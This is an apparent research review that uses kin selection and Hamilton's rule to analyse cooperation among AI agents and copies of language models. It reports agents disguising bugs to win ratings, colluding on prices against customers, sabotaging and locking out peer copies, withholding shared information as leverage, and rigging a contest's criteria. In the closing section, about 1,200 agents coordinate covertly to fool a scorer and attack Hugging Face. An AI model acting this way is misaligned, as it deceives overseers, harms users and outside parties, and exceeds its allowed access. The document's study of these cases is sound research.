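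The last row needs a different explanation, because the bots there rarely defect. Agents trained on their own reward earned so much because they exploited the cooperators, which Leibo and colleagues describe as the rational objective for a visitor. A helpful visitor would earn less. But the group-trained agents' score of 5.7 is also far below the 20.5 they earned by cooperating with one another, so they may have met the bots less often or misjudged how the bots would play.

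These scores leave out the strangers' earnings. If an agent helped a stranger in the donation game and got nothing back, Melting Pot's main score would include the agent's loss but not the stranger's larger gain. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the agent was generous or incompetent.

Leibo and colleagues measured the strangers' earnings separately, in scenarios where the tested agents were not in the majority. On average, the strangers earned more beside agents trained on group reward than beside agents trained on individual reward. The exceptions were the games of chemistry and cooking, in which the group-trained agents had learned too little to be useful. In the game of chicken, the strangers gained a lot, but somewhat unevenly, because not all of them found a cooperative agent to exploit.

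Training for teamwork therefore did not stop these agents from helping outsiders. They resembled animals that evolved among kin and never had to tell kin from strangers. The results do not show that the agents valued the strangers' payoffs, since an agent that had only ever learned to cooperate would behave the same way. Distinguishing these explanations would require an agent that knows how to exploit a stranger and has the chance to do so, but the group-trained agents had little opportunity to learn exploitation.

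Group reward did not always reduce the tested agents' own scores among strangers. In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, agents trained with the V-MPO method scored 0 in training under individual rewards and 189 under group reward. The group-trained agents also scored higher in all six tests with unfamiliar bots, because they had learned a skill that the individually trained agents lacked and that helped whichever bots they played with.

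### OpenAI Five with human teammates

OpenAI Five trained with copies of itself in every hero slot. But at the April 2019 event where it beat the Dota 2 world champions, OpenAI (2019) also staged a match with humans and agents on the same teams. The commentators Sheever and Blitz played on one side, Capitalist and ODPixel played on the other, and agents controlled the remaining heroes. OpenAI had expected playing with humans to require special training and was surprised by how well the mixed teams worked.

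Sheever said afterwards that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point", referring to the hero played by one of her computer teammates. She said it tried to help because it wrongly assumed she knew what she was doing, and that human teammates seldom trusted her like that.

One explanation is that the agent helped whoever occupied the teammate's slot. OpenAI had raised team spirit during training, so the agent's reward depended heavily on how the other heroes on its side did. Those heroes had always been worth helping, so it had no reason to learn to check who controlled them. Both sides in the match contained humans and copies of the agent, and the agents worked with those on their own side and fought those on the other. This division can be explained by slot but not by shared weights or by being human.

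This explains why an agent would support Sheever, but the Viper's death may not have been a sacrifice. The agent had only ever had copies of itself as teammates. It may have joined a fight that it would have survived if a copy had been controlling Sheever's hero, and died because she played differently. The death would then be a failure of coordination, like an Overcooked agent waiting at the wrong pot. Sheever's own account fits this reading well. The agent may instead have given up its hero because that improved the team's chance of winning, which would be common interest rather than altruism.

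Researchers could separate these explanations by replaying the moment many times with different players in Sheever's place. If the agent stepped in equally often for a human, a copy and a weak program, its behavior would depend on the slot rather than the player filling it. If it stepped in less often for players with an unfamiliar style, it would be responding to something about the player. If the Viper usually survived with a copy in Sheever's place, the agent probably expected to survive with her too.

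Good results in such matches are also weak evidence of coordination. Carroll and colleagues point out that mixed teams in Dota may do well because the agents are so strong individually. Sheever wanted to win, and the agents' training reward included winning. If she had wanted to practise a risky move at the team's expense, that reward would not have favoured helping her.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the human's own payoff is the common return. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to Fern and colleagues in 2014 and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

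reward = R(state, human's action, assistant's action; θ)

Here θ is the human's goal. Only the human knows θ, so the assistant has to infer it from what the human does.

This uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to ask questions. Suppose it is 70% sure that its user wants a door in a wall rather than a window. The pair gains 1 point if the assistant builds the right one and loses 1 if it builds the wrong one, so guessing yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the assistant asks first, the pair gets 1 point minus a penalty for the interruption, so asking is better whenever the penalty is less than 0.6. When the assistant is 95% sure, guessing yields 0.9 points on average, and asking is better only if the penalty is less than 0.1.

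Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance games in a version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. Only the human sees the plan of the house to be built, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct change to the blocks gives both the human and the assistant 1 point, and each incorrect change takes 1 point from both.

With a standard policy gradient method, the assistant's guesses were mostly wrong early in training, and it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous. Every correct block the human places leaves one fewer for the assistant to earn points from, so the assistant could gain by keeping the human from building, even though both have the same house as their goal.

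AssistanceZero, the method that worked, trains a network to predict the plan and the human's next actions, and uses these predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. The assistant could also learn from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

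Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. The test was a kind of cross-play, because the assistant had trained with a simulated human based on 18 recorded building sessions by five people. An assistance game gives the assistant the right incentive, but the assistant can still misread people who behave differently from the simulated human.

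The assistant in this game has a stronger incentive to help than a clone does. Between clones, Hamilton's rule favours help only when the benefit exceeds the helper's cost. The assistant has no separate payoff, so a cost to it counts only if it matters to the human. An assistant that solves the game is therefore never unwilling to help that human. Other people's payoffs count only as far as the human's goal includes them, so the assistant would also help its user at a stranger's expense.

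### Approval is a different payoff

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots, also relies on people, who compare or rate the model's answers. Training then rewards the model for answers people are likely to prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people can mistakenly approve of unhelpful actions, which gives the model an incentive to deceive them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the assistant achieved the human's goal, regardless of what the human believes.

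Suppose that a coding assistant cannot fix a bug. If it admits this, it gets a rating of 0. If it disguises the bug, it gets +3 from a user who is fooled and −1 from a user who notices. When users notice with probability d, the average rating for the disguise is

3(1 − d) − d = 3 − 4d

Disguising the bug therefore earns a better rating than honesty unless users notice more than 75% of the time. If the disguised bug leaves the user 1 point worse off whether or not they notice it, the honest answer is always better for the user. Training on ratings would teach the assistant to harm the user even though it gives full weight to the user's approval. A young cuckoo exploits a similar mismatch, because its foster parents respond to its begging and not to how feeding it affects the spread of their genes.

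Approval and payoff would match if people saw all the consequences of an answer and rated it accordingly, but they often see only the answer. Laidlaw and colleagues note that feedback on single replies also discourages clarifying questions, because a question may be rated lower than a confident guess even when it would lead to a better result later.

Their Minecraft experiment avoided the problem because the training software had the plan of the house and could check every block. Most human goals come without such a plan. For coding, Laidlaw and colleagues propose rewarding the assistant when its program passes tests that the user cannot see, so that it gains by finding bugs the user would miss. For other tasks, they suggest simulating users with written goals and rewarding the assistant when a second language model judges that it achieved them. They expect less deception because the judge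 would be given the goal and be as capable as the assistant, but an assistant that learned to fool the judge would still be rewarded for it.

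## Copies of one language model: matching choices, favouritism and conflict

In an assistance game or under a team reward, an agent's reward depends on someone else's result. Copies of a language model often interact without a shared reward, each working for a different user. If they still help each other, the cause must be their instructions, habits learned in earlier training, or something about being copies.

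### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an agent plays one round of the donation game with an exact copy and cares only about its own payoff. Both have the same weights and prompt, so the agent expects the copy to reach the same conclusion it does. With b = 3 and c = 1, they get 2 each if both help and nothing if both refuse, so the agent helps. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, and philosophers call the game between copies the twin prisoner's dilemma.

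The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability m, the agent can expect 3m − 1 from helping and 3(1 − m) from refusing. Helping is better when m is above 2/3. For any b and c, the condition is

(2m − 1) × b > c

which is Hamilton's rule with 2m − 1 in place of r. The resemblance is more than formal. In evolution, r measures how much likelier a helper is than a non-helper to have a helpful partner. Here, 2m − 1 measures how much likelier the copy is to help if the agent helps than if it refuses.

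The argument fails under causal decision theory, a view associated with the philosopher David Lewis, which holds that an agent should count only the effects of its choice. The agent's choice has no effect on what the copy does, so refusing leaves the agent better off by 1. On this view, the superrational agent makes the same mistake as someone who goes out without a coat because people without coats tend to be in warm places. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an action by what would probably happen if it took that action, including what the action reveals about the copy.

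The evidential argument seldom matters between people because they rarely reason identically. It is harder to dismiss for AI agents because, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, two of them may use the same module to make decisions. If the copies' choices always match, neither can earn 3 by refusing while the other helps. Some theorists also treat the two choices as logically tied, like two printouts of one calculation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) justifies cooperation by having the agent model itself as part of the world, so that its own plans help it predict what similar agents will do. A causal decision theorist can accept that the copies' choices will match but deny that either copy controls the other, and the dispute remains open.

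*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, studies games in which each agent sees a single number measuring how similar the two agents are. Suppose both agents follow the policy "help if we are identical, otherwise refuse". If one agent switched to always refusing, the number would change, its partner would refuse too, and the agent that switched would earn 0 instead of 2. Even a causal decision theorist would therefore keep the cooperative policy. The paper proves that this number allows the same cooperative outcomes as letting the agents read each other's code.

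### Choosing alike without caring

None of these arguments requires an agent to value its copy's payoff. Compare two agents. One values only its own payoff but expects copies to choose as it does. The other values a copy's payoff as much as its own but ignores what its choice reveals about anyone else. They behave alike in the twin prisoner's dilemma and differ elsewhere:

| Situation | Expects copies to choose alike | Values a copy's payoff |
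|---|---|---|
| **Both copies choose whether to help** | Helps | Helps |
| **Only the agent can help, and its copy has no choice to make** | Refuses | Helps |
| **The partner is a different system that always chooses alike** | Helps | Refuses |

When only one copy can help, the other can't make a matching choice in return, so an agent has a reason to help only if it values the other's payoff. This makes the one-sided case a better test of kinship than a case where both copies can help.

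The test works best when the agent knows that it could never have been the one in need. If a coin toss decides which copy can help, a policy of helping chosen before the toss has an expected gain of 1 (half of 3 minus half of 1). A self-interested agent might therefore choose that policy and keep to it even after the toss makes it the helper.

### Similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models' choices depend on how similar the other player is. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and a similarity score from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each score. When given no score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of social dilemmas, likewise reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round games.

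With scores, six of the nine models always refused to help at 0% and always helped at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini refused at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every score.

The models switch to cooperation at roughly the similarity score where helping becomes in their own interest. In Kundu and colleagues' theory, similarity s is the probability that the other player would follow the agent if it changed its strategy. An agent that changes from refusing to helping then gains sb − c, and full cooperation becomes the only stable outcome in their game once s is above 1/2. Not all the models interpreted the score this way. Most assumed that a partner that failed to match them would refuse, but a few assumed that it would do the opposite of what they did. With b = 2 and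 c = 1, helping is in a model's interest when similarity is above 50% on the first assumption and above 75% on the second.

The models' written reasoning also suggests self-interest. A second language model searched it for 17 kinds of justification and found that maximising one's own payoff was important for every model and at every score. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. Concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. The reasoning fits the behaviour, since the same models refused when they had no score, though written reasoning does not always reflect why a model acts. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which cooperation depended on whether agents expected a partner to reason as they did, not on whether the partner was the same model.

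Some of this cooperation was poorly reasoned. In some runs, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't predict how a player will choose. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more at higher scores. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, at a score of 100%. A meaningless high score can evidently encourage cooperation, much as people are more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday. An outsider with a high score could exploit this without being similar at all.

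Further training can weaken superrational reasoning, in which a copy helps because it expects the other copies to choose as it does. When training credits each attempt for beating its group's average, a copy that decides to help on these grounds gets less credit than one that refuses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes this effect on Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model. Copies could therefore learn to stop helping each other with no change in how much they care about one another.

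### Telling a model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave models a more direct cue than a similarity score by telling them that they were playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players each received 10 points and decided how many to put in a common pool. The pool grew by 60% and was split equally, so for each point contributed, the giver lost 0.2 points and the other player gained 0.8. If the players had to contribute all or nothing, a self-interested agent would do better by contributing as long as it expected the other player to match its choice more than 62.5% of the time.

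The first experiment paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. Half the time, the researchers told each model that it faced "another AI agent". The other half, they told it falsely that it faced itself, so that GPT-4o, for example, believed it was playing GPT-4o. They also told each model to favour the group, to favour itself, or neither. The false name changed average contributions per round as follows:

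| Model | Both players told to favour the group | Both players told to favour themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| **Qwen3** | −2.8 | +2.6 |

Superrationality and kinship both predict the increase among players told to favour themselves, but neither explains the decrease among players told to favour the group. Each contributed point raised the joint total by 0.6, so a player told to favour the group had no reason to contribute less when playing with itself than with a stranger. Long and Teplica suspect that these models became wary of a partner as capable as they were.

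The wording of the prompts also mattered. In the first experiment, the researchers repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on this, once counting its "SEVENTH reminder". When they reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasons, no average difference exceeded 1.3 points. Some of the original effect may therefore have been a reaction to an odd prompt that repeatedly named the opponent.

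In the third experiment, four copies of one model played together, and the researchers told them either that they faced other AI agents or that they faced themselves. The players were copies in both conditions, so any difference came from the information and not from the weights. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told that it faced itself and should favour the group. Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told that it faced itself and should favour itself. Llama 4 Maverick contributed less under the instruction to favour itself, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. These effects are less consistent than the favouritism expected from an animal that treated clones as kin.

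All the players in these games could contribute, and they saw the results of each round before the next. A generous player might have been expecting a copy to make the same choice, hoping to benefit from its generosity in later rounds, or valuing the copy's payoff. The experiments can't distinguish between these motives.

### When matching choices backfire

Copies can also make the same choice without taking the match into account. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several cases among the company's Claude models. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writers' workshop with no set topic, several agents independently chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

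In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. They matched closely enough for the superrational argument to apply, but the similarity gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if it recognises that its copies will defect when it does. The same problem appeared when agents shared a computer system with limited capacity. Each flooded the system with requests to get its own jobs through, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

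Agents did cooperate when they acted as competing shops. Anthropic gave three to eight agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

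The shops did not need to care about one another to cooperate, since each made more money by keeping prices up. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* makes the same point about formal mechanisms for cooperation, which aim to make cooperation worthwhile for agents that pursue only their own payoffs. The shops' customers paid more because of this cooperation, so agents that work well together are not necessarily good for people.

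### A taste for model-written text

Favouritism towards copies could also appear when one agent chooses whose work to buy, read or recommend. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. They showed each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

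Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for paper abstracts (78% for models, 61% for humans) and films (70% and 58%). When GPT-3.5 wrote the texts, the gap for films disappeared. The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, so the size of the gaps is uncertain, though a small sample can't easily explain the gap for products.

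The models may not have been favouring AI authors as such. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that the experiment did not label the texts as human or AI. Laurito and colleagues did not assume that the models recognised who had written each text, and they suggest that a model's style may make whatever it describes seem more appealing.

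If copies were like kin, a model should prefer its own text to text by other models. Laurito and colleagues' data can answer this, because the same five models wrote the descriptions and judged them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, compared how often the judges chose model-written text over human text when it came from their own model and when it came from another:

| | Judge's own model wrote it | Another model wrote it |
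|---|---|---|
| **Products** | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| **Paper abstracts** | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| **Films** | 67.4% | 62.0% |

Across all three sets, judges favoured their own model by 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a 5-point preference but could have missed a 3-point one. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the result, but the analysis uses public data that anyone can check.

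The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and other settings give different results. TRAILS, a research institute, reports in *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* that models screening job applicants may prefer résumés written by the same model over those written by people or rival models. Żatuchin cites a comparison in which 20 models judged equally good answers; eight favoured their own and nine marked their own down. A model may also prefer its own answers because they are easier for it to follow or agree with what it already believes, so even a real preference for its own work need not involve recognising a copy.

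A judge in these experiments gives up nothing by choosing one text over another, so its choice is not altruism. The shared taste also benefits a wider group than kinship would, including models that have none of the judge's weights and people who use those models to write. It favours any text in the familiar style, which puts people who write without a model at a disadvantage.

### Withholding free help

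Under Hamilton's rule, even a distant relative should help when the cost c is zero, because r × b is greater than zero for any positive r. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) created this situation with groups of ten copies of one model. Each agent had tasks that required four pieces of information, and other agents held most of the pieces. Agents could ask for pieces and send them free of charge. A sender kept its own copy, and sharing had no effect on its revenue.

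The researchers told every agent to maximise the group's revenue and to cooperate, but did not tell them that the others were copies. A group playing perfectly completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups running OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of that, while groups running the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

Poor results might reflect unwillingness to share or simple incompetence. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues had software take over one half of the exchange. In some runs, it requested every missing piece, so agents mainly had to send them. In others, it answered every request, so agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit their work. The results, as a share of perfect play, were:

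| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The first three models did well when they didn't have to send anything but badly when sending was their main job. The o3 agents' private notes suggest that they withheld information deliberately. In about 39% of the notes, agents mentioned holding information back, using it as leverage or putting their own tasks first, and in one an agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output.

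The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to answer requests is weaker. In normal play it answered 95% of them, and its notes almost never mentioned withholding. Its output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests, which should have made the job easier. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it, so its low score in that test is poor evidence of unwillingness.

Every group consisted of ten copies of one model, yet the Gemini groups shared almost everything and the o3 groups bargained. The differences must come from what each model had learned before the experiment and how it interpreted its instructions. If identical weights alone made agents even slightly like kin, the o3 agents should have readily given away what they could share without losing anything. The agents didn't know they were copies, so the result doesn't show whether knowing would have changed their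 behaviour.

### Three copies with incompatible goals

Anthropic's August experiments also put copies in direct conflict. Anthropic told three instances of one model, each with its own machine, to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a fourth machine. Each instance had to convert it to a different language, so they could not all succeed. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models, for four hours at a time.

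Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. They stopped one another's programs, cut off one another's access and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups: those that ended by force, when one agent locked out the rest; by passivity, when all but one gave up; or by truce, when all of them agreed on a resolution; and those that never settled.

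With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or did not settle. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. But Mythos agents often locked the others out first, and in some runs they later reversed this and made peace, so greater capability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

Agents that reached a truce had usually realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. Many apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that "my peers have behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had not.

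Several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. In one group, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The Rust version won, and the other two agents conceded, abandoning what their users had asked for. The agents avoided a destructive fight, but the Rust agent had pursued its own goal throughout.

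The early sabotage is hard to reconcile with strong kinship. An agent that valued its copies' success as much as its own would not mind which language won, and would want to avoid a damaging fight. Superrational agents would also have held back, since each could expect its copies to answer sabotage with sabotage. The agents may not have acted on either reason because they did not realise they were facing copies of themselves. OpenAI Five's heroes also fought copies of themselves, but their training rewarded them for it, whereas here a conflict between ordinary instructions was enough to start a fight.

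The truces are not good evidence of kinship either. In every run the agents were copies of one model, either Opus 4.6 or Mythos 5, so identical weights can't explain why one model made peace much more often than the other. Anthropic attributes success partly to how consistently a model considers what others are thinking and how they will react. An agent with that habit might make peace just as readily with a different model.

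To measure the effect of being copies, researchers could run the same conflict with mixed groups of equally capable models and tell only some of the groups who their peers are. They could also let an agent that has finished its work spend some of its remaining budget on a stranded agent that can never return the favour. If it gave up more for a copy than for an equally needy stranger, without being told to, it would be treating the copy as kin.

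## Language-model agents trained in teams and the July 2026 incident

Developers now train language models to work in teams. Typically a main agent divides up a task, and subagents, which may be copies of it, each work on one part and report back. A full team reward leads to the same rule for helping as kinship between clones, so this training might produce models that make sacrifices for other agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents with separate tasks found a way to talk to one another, and some of them risked or gave up their own scores to help the others. This is the closest thing so far to a test of the analogy outside games, but it was an accident, so it wasn't set up to separate kinship from other causes.

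### Who gets the reward in team training

In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that existing methods rewarded each model individually, so designers had to create a complex reward for each agent to encourage collaboration. Their method, MAGRPO, applies GRPO's comparison with the group average to whole teams. *MAS-OPD* (2026) explains that a team attempts the same task several times, and every agent in an attempt gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed.

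If one attempt scores 3 and another scores 1, every agent in the first gets +1 and every agent in the second gets −1. Effective relatedness within a team is therefore 1. Ordinary GRPO makes copies that attempt the same task compete, so the relatedness between them is slightly negative, but MAGRPO makes whole teams compete instead, and teams cannot affect one another's results. Credit assignment is still hard, though Amato reports that on long tasks with rare rewards, a method that also trains a network to estimate the team's expected future reward does considerably better.

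*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained one small model both to lead a team and to serve as its subagents, so all the agents share weights. The lead agent can only assign work, while the subagents search in parallel for information to fill in a large table. Every agent receives the same team reward for the finished table. Xu and colleagues preferred this to a more complex scheme, which they feared the agents might learn to exploit. They also averaged the training update over the agents in each attempt, because lead agents otherwise tend to call in more and more subagents without improving the answer. On a standard measure of the tables' accuracy and completeness, the trained team scored 40.0%, compared with 31.2% for an untrained team and 41.3% for a model nearly 170 times as large working alone.

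In M-GRPO, the main agent and the subagent have separate weights and different rewards. Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, rewarded the main agent only for its final answer (90% for correctness and 10% for format). A subagent's reward was

0.1 × format + 0.4 × correctness of the final answer + 0.5 × grade for its own subtask

where another language model gave the grade. If correctness and the grade both run from 0 to 1, the weights give the subagent an effective relatedness of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, to the main agent.

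Comparing attempts lowers this a little, because training subtracts from each subagent's reward the average over 64 subagent calls, eight from each of eight attempts. A subagent's own grade counts in one of those 64 rewards, but the correctness of its team's answer counts in eight. The weight on correctness therefore falls by an eighth, to 0.35, and the weight on the grade by only a sixty-fourth, to about 0.49. The ratio of the two weights is 0.71, so a subagent should give up 0.1 of its own grade if this raises the expected correctness of the final answer by more than about 0.14. The main agent has an effective relatedness of zero to the subagent, since the subagent's grade is not part of the main agent's reward.

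Hong and colleagues chose these weights for much the same reasons that OpenAI adjusted team spirit in Dota 2. Too much weight on the final answer would penalise subagents for other agents' mistakes, and too much on the grade would teach them to earn high grades without helping the team. Training both the main agent and the subagents worked better than training only the main agent.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) explains that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with PARL, a method that updates the main agent while keeping the subagents fixed. A subagent's actions don't affect its weights, so it has no effective relatedness to any other agent and learns neither to help nor to refuse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that freezing the subagents is the most common approach and requires the fewest resources.

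The published reward formulas imply these values:

| Method | Whose weights training changes | Effective relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| **MAGRPO** | Every agent's | 1 between teammates |
| **WideSeek-R1** | One network in all roles | 1 between teammates |
| **M-GRPO** | Two separate networks | About 0.7 from subagent to main agent, 0 in the other direction |
| **PARL** | The main agent's only | None for subagents |

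*From Delegation to Coordination* proposes another arrangement, in which one network plays all the roles. The main agent gets credit for the team's result, and a judge model assesses how much each subagent's report could contribute. The judge does not see the final answer, so a subagent can earn credit for a useful report even if the main agent makes poor use of it and the team fails.

A WideSeek-R1 subagent submits no answer of its own, so it has no individual score to lose by helping. It can learn to work hard for the team without ever having to choose between its own success and a teammate's. An M-GRPO subagent has a separate grade, so it can face that choice.

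OpenAI has not made its own arrangement public. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI says it trains its leading models to communicate through a collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few subagents and divide up a task. It trained the internal research model that caused most of the incident for persistence and collaboration, among other things. It does not say whether the agents in that training shared a reward.

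### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had its own task and score. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some found a place to leave one another messages, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Within three hours of the first message on the main message board, 53 agents had posted there. By July 13, five days later, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

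Most of these agents had the same problem. Some ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible, and 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with impossible tasks could pass only by deceiving the automated scorer, so a general way to do that would have helped them all. About 700 agents also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

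Much, but not all, of the cooperation was therefore in the agents' own interest. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared their discoveries freely even when this didn't help with their own tasks. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then organised hundreds of other agents, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work from the newcomer, either directly or through others.

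The investigators noticed no free riding, such as an agent working only on its own task while urging others to do work that helped the whole group. Agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks, and a few did little else. The agents developed rules for asking others to wait, vetoing plans and taking charge of shared files, though these rules sometimes failed and led to quarrels.

The o3 agents that withheld free information and the Anthropic agents that sabotaged one another were also copies, so identical weights cannot explain this generosity. But the agents' situations also differed, because those on the message board mostly wanted the same thing, whereas Anthropic's agents could not all succeed.

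### What the volunteers gave up

Some agents ran what Wijk and colleagues call self-risking experiments, which could ruin an agent's own attempt but might teach the others something useful. In one kind, an agent arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. It would never see the result, and a fault could make it fail its task. One agent considering this wrote that the information was "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." In another kind, an agent risked permanently losing access to the program it needed for its task.

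In Hamilton's terms, these agents gave up c so that others could gain b. But many volunteers thought they had little left to lose. Some had seen their answers by an unintended route and believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. These agents described themselves as "poisoned". Others were close to the end of their budgets.

Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of success of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The expected benefit is three more passed tasks. For an agent with an even chance of passing, c is 0.5, and Hamilton's rule favours the experiment if r is above 0.17. For an agent that thinks it has a 2% chance, c is 0.02, and r only has to be above 0.007, which is less than the relatedness of third cousins. If the second agent sacrificed its chance out of concern for its peers, it gave them some weight, but that weight could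 have been little more than 0.007.

The belief behind many of these decisions was wrong. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so an agent that thought it had lost any chance of passing could still have passed. Agents sometimes did lose a lot by volunteering, but only the loss an agent expected shows what it was willing to give up.

Agents that recruited volunteers appealed to this belief. When one volunteer delayed an experiment it had promised to run, another agent told it that "you are firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". The "oracle" was the information the experiment would yield. An agent that valued every peer's score as much as its own would care little whether its own score was at risk, while a selfish agent would not care about the benefit to others. The appeal makes most sense if the recruiter expected the volunteer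 to give its peers' scores some weight, but less than its own, which corresponds to an effective relatedness between 0 and 1. The volunteer was reluctant, but concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". The investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

Another agent was asked to end its run early, while it still had a very large budget left. It first worried that this would forfeit its chance, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Looking for volunteers among agents with little to lose is consistent with strong concern for the group, because a team that cared only about its total would also choose the members whose sacrifice would reduce that total least.

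The clearest refusal came from the agent that had first suggested sending information about the scorer after submission. Near the end of its own task, it estimated a risk of more than 10%, and then perhaps more than 20%, that its planned experiment would make it fail. It decided that too little remained to be learned and removed the experiment minutes before submitting. With 500 peers and an effective relatedness of 1, the experiment would be worth a 20% risk to one task if it raised each peer's chance of success by more than 0.04 percentage points. The agent must have thought the benefit was smaller than that, or given its peers much less weight than itself. Its estimates are also consistent with considering only its own score.

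### Who counted as a peer

The agents that used the board ran on two different models, about 95% on OpenAI's internal research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. To help only their copies, agents would have had to work out which model had written each message. Wijk and colleagues describe agents helping "peers" and "the collective", terms that cover agents on the board regardless of their weights.

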